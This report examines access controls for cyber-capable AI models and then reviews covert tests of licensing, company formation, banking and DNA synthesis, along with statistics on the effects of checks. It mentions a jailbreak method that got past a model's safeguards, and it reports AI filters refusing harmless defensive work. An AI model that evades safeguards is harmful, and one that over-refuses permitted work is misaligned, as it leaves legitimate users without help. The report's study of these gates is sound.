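The Commerce Department lifted its order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions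 on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went only to US organisations with government approval. Glasswing's foreign partners therefore had to wait for access.

GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public by August. The government still has a role in the most sensitive approvals, since it helps Anthropic review Specialized Access and expand Glasswing.

### Complaints about blocked work

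Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Anthropic doesn't dispute that its filters block harmless work. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios at Fable 5's launch that the company was being deliberately conservative, and had set a larger safety margin than for any earlier model because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

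The June order made the problem worse. Anthropic trained a classifier in response, and admits that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the gap that the classifier closed had exposed only routine defensive work.

Fable 5 has a separate safeguard against helping to develop advanced AI models, and at first users couldn't tell when it was active. After some of them complained, Anthropic kept the restriction, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users would see every switch to the weaker model and that programs using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

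Approval reduces these blocks, but both companies warn approved users to expect some refusals of legitimate work. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue fixes the gap that left Hugging Face's staff without a leading model during their incident (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). It can do so only for teams that already have approval. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would be slow for someone who has just discovered a break-in.

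### Complaints about retention and discretion

Anthropic acknowledges that keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers", and some customers began legal and compliance reviews, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Faces Legal, Security and Access Pushback*. A security team's conversations may describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet, so its reluctance to leave copies with another company is understandable.

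The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without it. Anthropic then has no stored record to compare with the purpose they gave, and has to rely more on the original approval. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This might satisfy both Anthropic and its customers if Anthropic can still examine suspicious conversations. OpenAI doesn't include zero retention with trusted access by default.

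The companies also have wide discretion over who gets in. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff can't overturn the result or explain it further. This stops people from reapplying until they pass by chance, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. OpenAI has made at least one mistake, when a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the people affected to apply again under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access.

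Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. If they qualify for a lower tier, they can use it while they wait. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants have no outside body to appeal to, although Anthropic itself called for a transparent, fair and clear statutory process when the government cut off Anthropic's models in June.

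## Covert tests: what happens when investigators pose as applicants

Investigators can pose as applicants to find out what gatekeepers check in practice, rather than what written rules say they should check. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way three times. Academics have done the same with company-formation firms, banks and makers of synthetic DNA.

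### A radioactive-materials licence for a paper company

A US company that uses radioactive material, for example in the moisture gauges common on construction sites, needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing from the NRC. The licence limits which materials the company may hold and how much of each, and the company shows the licence to the seller when buying material.

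Regulators rank quantities of radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. Category 3 starts at the amount that can permanently injure someone who handles it, and category 2 starts at ten times that amount. GAO's tests all concerned category 3. GAO worries that terrorists could use such material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test, in which investigators invented two companies that supposedly needed gauges. One applied to NRC and the other to a state. NRC's guidance listed 12 screening steps, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. The NRC examiner asked the company to promise that the gauges would return to its office before going to a new site. The company had no office, but the investigators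 faxed the promise, and the licence arrived four weeks after they had applied. According to PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007), when an NRC employee asked to speak to the applicant's boss, the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes and came back pretending to be the boss.

The licence covered five gauges. The investigators altered their copy to remove the limit and arranged to buy 45 from two suppliers, one of which offered a volume discount. A supplier's representative said the company compares each order with the quantity on the customer's licence but doesn't check with NRC that the licence is accurate.

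Maryland, the state in the test, stopped the other application without discovering that the company was fake. Its examiner said she would inspect the office and storage facilities first, as the state does for all new applicants. The investigators had neither, so they withdrew the application.

NRC suspended its licensing programme while it worked out what to fix, then promised to visit every new applicant for such material or have them come in for an interview. NRC (2007) also disputed the danger, comparing the radiation from a bomb made with the gauges to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. An independent panel blamed NRC for publishing its procedure, which let the investigators know every step in advance, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The panel wanted NRC to remove details that could help malevolent applicants.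 But secrecy would also make the process harder for honest companies, and a site visit works even when applicants know about it, because they still need a site to show.

### Three empty offices

By the time of the second test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its own offices and the states to visit every unknown applicant. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office rented vacant space for three invented companies, left it unfurnished, and applied for one radioactive source for each company, just below the category 2 threshold. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, quotes the team as saying it designed the test to fail.

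An NRC office and one state visited, found inadequate safety facilities and did not issue a licence. In the other state, an official accepted the investigators' assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The state later concluded that the official had not followed all its procedures, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The investigators used the real licence to order one source and an altered copy to order another from a different seller. Both sellers were ready to deliver, and the two sources together would have made a category 2 quantity. Splitting the purchase worked because neither seller could see the other's order.

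*Nuclear Security*, GAO's 2016 report on the test, counts the controls as effective in two of three cases. An attacker who spent some money on shelves, locks and warning signs might have done better against the same examiners. The NRC responded with more training and reminded the states not to assume that applicants are acting in good faith.

### Forged licences

In the third test the investigators set up five shell companies with websites and sent forged licences straight to sellers, bypassing the regulators. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two US sellers shipped category 3 quantities, and the investigators refused the deliveries so the material was returned. A third seller, based abroad, checked the licence with the state named on it, which recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

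US rules did not require that seller to ask, and it risked losing a sale by asking. Sellers must verify a licence for category 1 or 2 material with the regulator or through the NRC's online system, but for category 3 they can rely on a copy from the buyer. GAO had recommended closing this gap in 2016.

NRC agreed that sellers should have to verify these licences too, but refused to order it immediately. It argued that GAO looked at the consequences of a dirty bomb without considering how likely one was. GAO replied by citing an accident at the University of Washington, in which less than a category 3 quantity of caesium caused $156 million in cleanup and other costs. In March 2024 NRC's commissioners could not agree on the draft rule, and two years later GAO reported no further action. NRC plans to add QR codes and similar features to its licences and expects to finish in early 2027.

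### Asking for an untraceable company

Shell companies have no real business, and criminals use them to hide who owns money. International standards require the firms that set them up to identify the real owner, much as banks must. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms did this by sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries. The senders were fictitious consultants who wanted to reduce tax, limit their liability and keep the company confidential, and they asked what identity documents the firm would need. Some came from low-risk countries, while others resembled corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

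The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Firm's response | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
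| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among firms that replied, 22% in the first round and about a quarter in the second would have formed a company without identifying the customer. A customer who kept trying would have needed about 11 emails to find such a firm in the first round and 10 in the second. The rise is too small to mean much, and the samples differ because the researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time. But a decade of new laws on company ownership produced no visible improvement.

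In the first round, a customer had to send more than 25 emails to find a non-compliant firm in an offshore centre, but only about 10 in rich OECD countries, many of which had written the standards. Most US firms ignored the emails, but more than 40% of those that replied asked for no identification.

In both rounds, firms gave high-risk customers much the same answers as low-risk ones. A firm can comply with the identification rule without judging risk if it asks every customer for a certified passport, but a firm that never asks for one is not weighing the customer's story.

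### Reminding firms of the law

In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) tested whether firms were more likely to follow the rules if the customer mentioned them. They emailed 1,639 firms in 176 countries between March 2011 and July 2012. Some emails cited the international standard on identification. Others also warned of legal penalties, or added that reputable businesspeople want to do the right thing. The customers still wanted to disclose as little as possible. The dates and method overlap with the first round of *Global Shell Games*, so the two results are probably not independent.

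| What the email mentioned | Firm asked for certified ID | Firm asked for no ID | Firm refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 19.5% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| The standard | 16.8% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| The standard and penalties | 16.4% | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| The standard and good conduct | 16.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |

The percentages in the first column fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. They should have risen if the reminders had worked. The only statistically significant change in the table is that fewer firms refused customers who mentioned penalties.

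Firms in tax havens did react to the email's wording. When it mentioned penalties, the share asking for certified ID fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, while the share that didn't reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Some firms may have ignored the email to avoid a worrying customer, which also denies that customer a company. When the email appealed to good conduct, refusals rose from 5.7% to 14.5%.

Allred and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour with official ratings of their countries' laws. The ratings explained less than 4% of the variation between firms, even for the rule on identifying owners. A gate's written rules can therefore be a poor guide to how it works in practice.

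Both experiments stopped before the customer bought anything, so a firm could in theory have demanded a passport later. One of the researchers had earlier taken the process to its last step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements. Missing replies are harder to interpret, because a firm may have found the email suspicious or had no time to answer it. When the team later sent an innocuous enquiry to the firms that had not replied, fewer than 5% answered, so most of the missing replies were probably not judgements about the customer.

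### Banks, risk and reward

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account. For *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to request accounts by email. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, the sample was 12 companies, 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that form companies and help them open accounts.

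The researchers varied the risk by changing the company's country of registration and the wording of the email. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, those from Pakistan suggested terrorist financing, and those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested secrecy. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the harmless comparison. The researchers also varied the reward by giving each company an annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

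Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely. In the experiment, they treated high- and low-risk companies almost alike in offering accounts and in asking who owned the company. Terrorist financing was a partial exception, leading to more refusals and unanswered emails. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the real owner's, so a hired representative's passport would have been enough.

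Higher revenue also made little difference. This counts against the explanation that banks knowingly accept dirty money when it pays well, since a bank that weighed profit against risk should have responded to at least one of the two. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines instead. If so, raising penalties might change less than rewriting the routine, because the employee who answers the email isn't weighing profit against penalties.

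The experiment measured only banks' answers to an initial request, not their later monitoring of payments.

### Ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus

Biologists buy custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a small piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In the following years, suppliers formed trade groups and agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Voluntary US guidance from 2010 advised suppliers that found one to ask the biosafety officer at the customer's institution whether the customer had a legitimate need for it.

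With the FBI's approval, a team at MIT later ordered from 38 suppliers, requesting fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The customer used a false name, had no publications in molecular biology, and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. One of the researchers told the US Senate that 36 of the suppliers shipped the fragments (Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

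*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports that only one of the 36 DNA suppliers asked for authorisation from a third party. That supplier had noticed the investigators were also ordering DNA for the poison ricin, but it shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

The suppliers had broken no law, because US rules control complete DNA that can produce the virus but not the fragments. Several members of the main trade group told the team that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless on its own. A supplier can't see what a customer orders elsewhere. Suppliers also said that if they held up legal orders to verify the research, customers would move to less careful competitors. The trade group has asked Congress to regulate the industry, which suggests that this complaint is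 more than an excuse.

For most suppliers, the researchers could not tell whether screening had missed the sequences or staff had seen them and not followed up. Producing an infectious virus from the fragments would also take further skilled work. Edison and colleagues think this strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related strains have given people some immunity. They did not test Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40% of the market.

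Some weeks after the FBI was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the team again placed orders with eight US companies outside the trade group, this time for fragments that were easier to recognise. All eight shipped them without asking for authorisation.

### Screening rules since the test

In October 2023 the US health department extended its guidance to more kinds of genetic material and advised suppliers to verify the legitimacy of anyone who orders a sequence of concern. An executive order then made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. A new order in 2025 reversed this, and in June 2026 Epstein and colleagues described the future of US screening as uncertain.

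France regulates some fragments as well as complete sequences. After the government publicised this in 2024, more suppliers to French researchers began using screening tools, including companies that had declined free ones. Edison and colleagues take this as evidence that a legal duty works where voluntary guidance fails. This explanation also fits the suppliers' complaint, because a duty on all suppliers removes the advantage of not asking.

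Edison and colleagues propose having researchers register before buying regulated fragments, letting suppliers confirm the registration automatically, and tracking orders across companies. They also want regular covert tests. EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium, is planning a series of tests that would send orders through suppliers' normal channels (*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*).

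### Where the useful evidence came from

Across GAO's three tests, six sellers received an altered or forged licence. Five relied on the document and accepted it, while the sixth contacted the issuer and exposed the forgery. The sample is small, but the reason for the difference is clear. Contacting the issuer checks the licence against the regulator's records, which a forger cannot change even though they can put anything on the licence itself.

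However, an issuer's confirmation is only as reliable as its check of the applicant. In the second test, one state had issued a genuine licence to a fake company. A seller who called that state would have detected the altered copy, but the state would have confirmed the original as genuine.

A site visit, or the prospect of one, stopped three of the four applications that faced it. The fourth got through because the official accepted the applicant's word about things he or she could have checked by looking more closely at the site. Visits cost more than phone calls and are harder to arrange when the applicant is abroad.

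Both checks establish whether a business or licence is real, but not what the applicant wants the material for. No gatekeeper in these tests caught an applicant by recognising that the stated purpose was false.

GAO's results fit the prediction that impostors fail more often where the gatekeeper checks with a third party. But GAO sent no honest applicants for comparison, so the results can't show whether impostors passed the paperwork checks as often as honest companies do.

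None of these tests involved an AI access programme, but AI developers accept both kinds of evidence. When Anthropic looks up a penetration tester's certificate in the certifier's directory, it does what the sixth seller did. A redacted contract from the applicant is closer to the faxed licence, unless Anthropic contacts the client.

### How many attackers try, and what happens to them later

A covert test estimates the chance that an impostor gets approval, which is p in the deterrence inequality. It does not estimate how many real attackers apply, or q, the chance of catching them afterwards.

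In an interview about the 2022 test, GAO director Allison Bawden said that no material was yet known to have reached the wrong hands through the gaps in licensing. Perhaps few people have tried to exploit the gaps, or nobody has noticed those who succeeded. NRC officials did know of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990. In one case, in 2019, a technician stole three devices from his workplace in Arizona and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. He already had access through his job, so better checks on licence applicants would not have prevented the theft.

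The investigators also stopped before later controls could take effect. They turned away deliveries and ended correspondence once they had an answer. An inspector might have found the empty office a few months later, or a bank might have questioned the shell company's first large payment.

Investigators do not behave quite like attackers. They have expert help and no fear of prison, which probably makes them bolder, but they have to keep the public safe. In 2022 GAO also tried to test border checks by importing radioactive material. It gave up partly because some foreign sellers would not use the shipping company it had vetted, a requirement a real smuggler could have ignored.

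## Statistics: what tighter checks did to harm and to honest users

Economists estimate how much harm a gate prevents by comparing deaths, crimes or prices before and after a rule changed on a known date, or between places that adopted it at different times. New rules often come with police raids and heavier penalties, so these comparisons rarely isolate the effect of checking purpose. They can show how much a whole system of checks reduced misuse, and for how long.

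### Cutting off a drug's ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government cracked down on suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares the drug market before and after the crackdown.

| Measure | Change after the crackdown |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
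| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |

The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests recovered more slowly, but were close to their original levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in *It's hard to change a market* on Adam Shostack's blog, call the operation possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attribute this temporary success to a highly concentrated market for the ingredients, and expect it to be hard to repeat for cocaine or heroin, which have less centralised sources.

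Later laws targeted over-the-counter medicines that contain the same kind of ingredient. States introduced these laws at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. It estimates that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%.

Fewer laboratories may not mean less methamphetamine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription for such medicines. They used data from places without the law to estimate what would have happened had it not passed (a synthetic counterfactual). They found no evidence that the law affected methamphetamine prices, which should have risen if the drug had become scarce. They conclude that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but probably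 won't change use much, because production may move out of state.

### Making doctors look at the record

Prescription databases let a doctor see whether a patient has recently obtained opioids elsewhere, so their effects are evidence about checks on individual applicants. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, studied claims from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a rule with the change in states that didn't. If a measure fell by 10% in the first group and 2% in the second, they would attribute a fall of about 8% to the rule.

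Seventeen states set up a database during those years without requiring doctors to consult it. These databases had no effect on misuse, likely in part because few doctors used them. In Florida, fewer than one doctor in ten had created a login after the first year. Dave, Grecu and Saffer, in *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, looked at admissions for addiction treatment instead of insurance claims and also found no substantial effect from simply having a database.

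Ten states required doctors to check the database in at least some circumstances. When New York did this in 2013, queries rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000. Across the ten states, the share of Medicare patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. The share with at least four "new patient" appointments in six months, another sign that a patient is looking for a willing doctor, fell by 15%.

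Buchmueller and Carey checked whether something else could explain these results. The states' trends had generally been similar before the rules changed, and the rules had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which patients rarely get from several doctors. The causal claim therefore seems fairly well supported.

Three of the ten states required a check only if the doctor already suspected the patient. Five required one for almost every patient, and these laws reduced excessive quantities the most. GAO's first covert test showed the same weakness in checks that depend on suspicion.

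The effect on health is less certain, because the fall in opioid poisonings was too small to rule out chance. After a state made checks compulsory, its residents also became more likely to get opioids from prescribers in other states, by about a third of a standard deviation, because the states' databases shared little or no data. The new telemedicine rule addresses this gap by requiring searches of several states' databases.

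Compulsory checks also affected patients with an obvious medical reason for pain relief. *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care*, by Neumark and Savych, found that the checks contributed to a decline in opioid use among people injured at work. Some of these patients may have avoided an addiction and others may have gone without treatment they needed, but a fall in prescriptions doesn't show which.

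### Florida after the pill mills

Pill mills were pain clinics that prescribed opioids freely to people who paid, so customers hardly needed a convincing story. *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder* reports that, at their peak, clinics in South Florida distributed a disproportionate share of the country's oxycodone. Overdose deaths in Florida rose 61% between 2003 and 2009, and the state responded with new laws and enforcement against the clinics.

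*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) compared overdose deaths in 2010 and 2012. Total overdose deaths fell by 16.7%, from 3,201 to 2,666, and the death rate from prescription drugs fell by 23.2%.

Their comparison has no control group, so it can't show how many of these deaths the measures prevented. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* reports that supplies of the two opioids began to fall at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. Those states introduced their databases in 2012, 2018 and 2003, so the databases can't easily explain the simultaneous decline. The same article links Florida's database to a 25% fall in opioid deaths. But so few doctors logged in at first that the action against clinics seems a more likely cause.

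The improvement did not last. *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation* reports that heroin use and counterfeit pills increased after Florida acted against the clinics, and that opioid deaths then rose sharply from 2014 to 2016 as fentanyl entered the supply. By 2021, fentanyl-related deaths were 50 times as common in the state as in 2010. Florida recorded 7,827 overdose deaths in 2022, nearly three times the 2012 figure.

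The closures can't be blamed for all of this. State totals can't show how many of the people who died had been clinic customers, and fentanyl also spread in other parts of the country. But the closures cut off a supply of pills without treating anyone's dependence on them, so some customers had a strong reason to switch to street drugs, which were often more dangerous.

### Millions of reports, thousands of convictions

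Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. That year the FBI arrested 5,957 people it could link to either kind of report, and 2,795 such people were convicted.

That is about one FBI conviction for every 1,700 suspicious activity reports. The ratio is only a rough guide, because other agencies also bring cases, several reports may concern one person, and a conviction can come years after the report. A second comparison avoids some of these problems. In five of the FBI's main programmes, including those on financial crime, terrorism and corruption, about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of the total, named somebody under investigation. As with rejected applicants in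 the base-rate example, a report by itself is weak evidence that someone is a criminal.

Investigators use the reports more as records to search than as prompts to open cases. The criminal investigation branch of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found at least one report on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases it opened, but only 11.7% of its cases began with a report. Cases that it recommended for prosecution and that had a report on file led to average seizures of $799 million and forfeitures of $454 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Teams that meet regularly to look for leads in the reports seized $385.4 million over the same three years, according to the IRS.

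Stolen money is easier to recover when someone reports the fraud quickly. FinCEN runs a separate programme that contacts foreign authorities after a victim reports a fraud. In 2025, victims and investigators reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to the programme. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million.

### How much criminal money the system stops

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, according to the calculation, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over 100 times what the authorities recover.

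Other estimates of the intercepted share are higher but still tiny. In an article for interest.co.nz, Pol cites a United Nations figure of 0.2% from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1% for Europe from 2016. All these percentages depend on a guess about the total amount of criminal money, which goes unreported, and Pol concedes that the data are too poor for a definitive finding.

A more basic objection is that recoveries don't measure deterrence. If a bank's checks deter a gang from laundering money, or from committing the crime at all, there is nothing to seize.

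Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, tried to measure the effect on crime directly. Countries make most of their improvements to anti-laundering rules around FATF evaluations. FATF schedules these far in advance, so their timing has little to do with a country's current crime rate. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries under evaluation with countries that were not.

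Detection and enforcement of money laundering rose by 31% in the evaluated countries, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years. The study doesn't rule out a deterrent effect, because crime data are noisy, four years may be too short, and better detection can make recorded crime rise while actual crime falls.

Effective checks should make laundering harder to buy, so its price is another test of whether they work. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. They did find evidence that the system helps the police pursue criminal enterprises, which fits the US figures. They blame the wider failure partly on large banks that repeatedly neglected their duties and on regulators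 who supervised them inadequately.

Tighter rules in one place can also send laundered money elsewhere. According to a study by Colella, Maskus and Peri, described in Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025), more of this money went into American property and front companies with few employees after Caribbean tax havens strengthened their rules in 2009. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* explains that the researchers compared US counties with many links to those havens with counties that had few. They estimate that the shift could have added $14 billion to the value of US businesses, equal to about a tenth of the country's annual market in illegal drugs.

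### Restricted chips that reached China

Export licences are meant to keep the most powerful AI chips from unapproved buyers in China. Researchers have estimated how many arrived anyway, usually counting in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of Chinese sellers of smuggled chips by the number of chips each was likely to sell. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined an updated version of the CNAS method with an approach that starts from criminal charges and press investigations outside China and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling.

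| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The later two of the three estimates both build on the first, so the three are not independent.

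The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with 25% as the middle value. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100 chips in known cases, a detection rate of 80% implies 125 smuggled chips, and a rate of 10% implies 1,000.

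The known cases are uncertain too. Epoch AI's list of allegations adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly 111,000 of these are chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Epoch AI had allowed that Megaspeed might have smuggled none. However, Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also cites a more recent report that a group of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That figure may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

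Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, counted only chips that documents explicitly mention. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips in about six months, and it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS considers these counts almost certainly too low, and they are better evidence of how smuggling works than of its scale.

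None of these figures shows how many chips the licences kept out, which depends on how many China would have bought without them. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls do raise costs for buyers. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, close to Zakaria's estimate of what arrived illegally.

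Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, which has generally been legal. According to the South Korean news report *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), the US government moved to restrict large-scale rentals of this kind on 19 November 2026 and added licence requirements for five more countries.

CNAS attributes both the smuggling and the uncertainty about its scale partly to a lack of resources at BIS. The agency's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms even though its responsibilities grew after 2022. Under the deterrence model, weaker enforcement should lead to more smuggling.

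### Lawful customers whom banks drop

Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that anti-money-laundering rules affect everyone who uses financial services and can limit access to them. The most serious limit is de-risking, in which a bank stops serving a whole group of customers, such as charities or money-transfer firms working in a particular country, instead of judging each one.

Closing accounts can make financial sense for a bank. Suppose it earns $500 a year from each of 1,000 customers who send money to a poor country with weak regulation, and closer monitoring would cost $600 a year for each. The bank would save money by closing all 1,000 accounts, even if 999 of the customers were honest. Fear of fines adds to the incentive. FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in the 2025 fiscal year, and a bank pays no comparable fine for turning away an honest customer.

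Low-income countries suffer most. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain countries to reduce their risk. South Sudan, which has been unable to comply with FATF's recommendations, has struggled to obtain international finance and has received less development aid.

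Banks in the covert tests treated high- and low-risk companies almost alike, but this doesn't rule out de-risking, because the tests measured replies to a first email. A bank can answer every enquiry in the same routine way and still decide at head office to leave a country.

Fracassi and colleagues estimate that a country's cross-border trade fell by 3.7% in the four years after a FATF evaluation. Trade fell less where the country's rules became more like those of its trading partners. Foreign investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors trust a better-regulated financial system. Fracassi and colleagues also cite a study of Colombia, where stricter enforcement reduced criminals' deposits. Banks then had less money to lend, so businesses with no connection to crime got fewer loans.

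### Researchers who wait

The burden on researchers is mostly delay. Officials estimate that the two stages of approval for using confidential US census records take roughly six to nine months in total before any work begins, which is a large part of a two-year grant. Research with Schedule I drugs has much shorter legal deadlines, but the DEA left at least one notice under the HALT Fentanyl Act unanswered.

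Official timetables also understate the loss because they cover only people who apply. A scientist who expects a long wait may choose a different drug or a public dataset, and no agency records the abandoned project. Counts of rejected applicants in any access programme have the same bias.

### What a check has to prevent to be worth its cost

On Pol's figures, anti-laundering controls would have to prevent about $297 billion of harm a year to cover the gap between their cost and the money they recover. If each dollar of criminal proceeds represents a dollar of harm, they would have to reduce crime for profit by about a tenth. A reduction of that size is not absurd, and crime data may be too noisy to reveal it, but nobody has shown one. The $297 billion figure also leaves out de-risking and lost trade.

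Compulsory database checks are easier to justify. If each query takes two minutes, New York's 40,000 daily queries use about 1,300 hours of medical staff's time a day, but most patients lose only those two minutes. Buchmueller and Carey estimate that compulsory checks in every state would save Medicare $174 million every six months on unnecessary appointments alone. The check is quick because the pharmacy has already recorded the evidence. However, the checks reduced doctor shopping by only 8% to 15% and did not clearly reduce poisonings.

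How long an effect lasts matters as much as its size. The 1995 crackdown halved hospital admissions for some months, and people who avoided an overdose in that time benefited even though the market recovered. A temporary restriction is worth more if others can use the time to reduce the danger permanently. Software companies, for example, could repair flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. A delay would do less good against a hazard that can't be fixed in a similar way.

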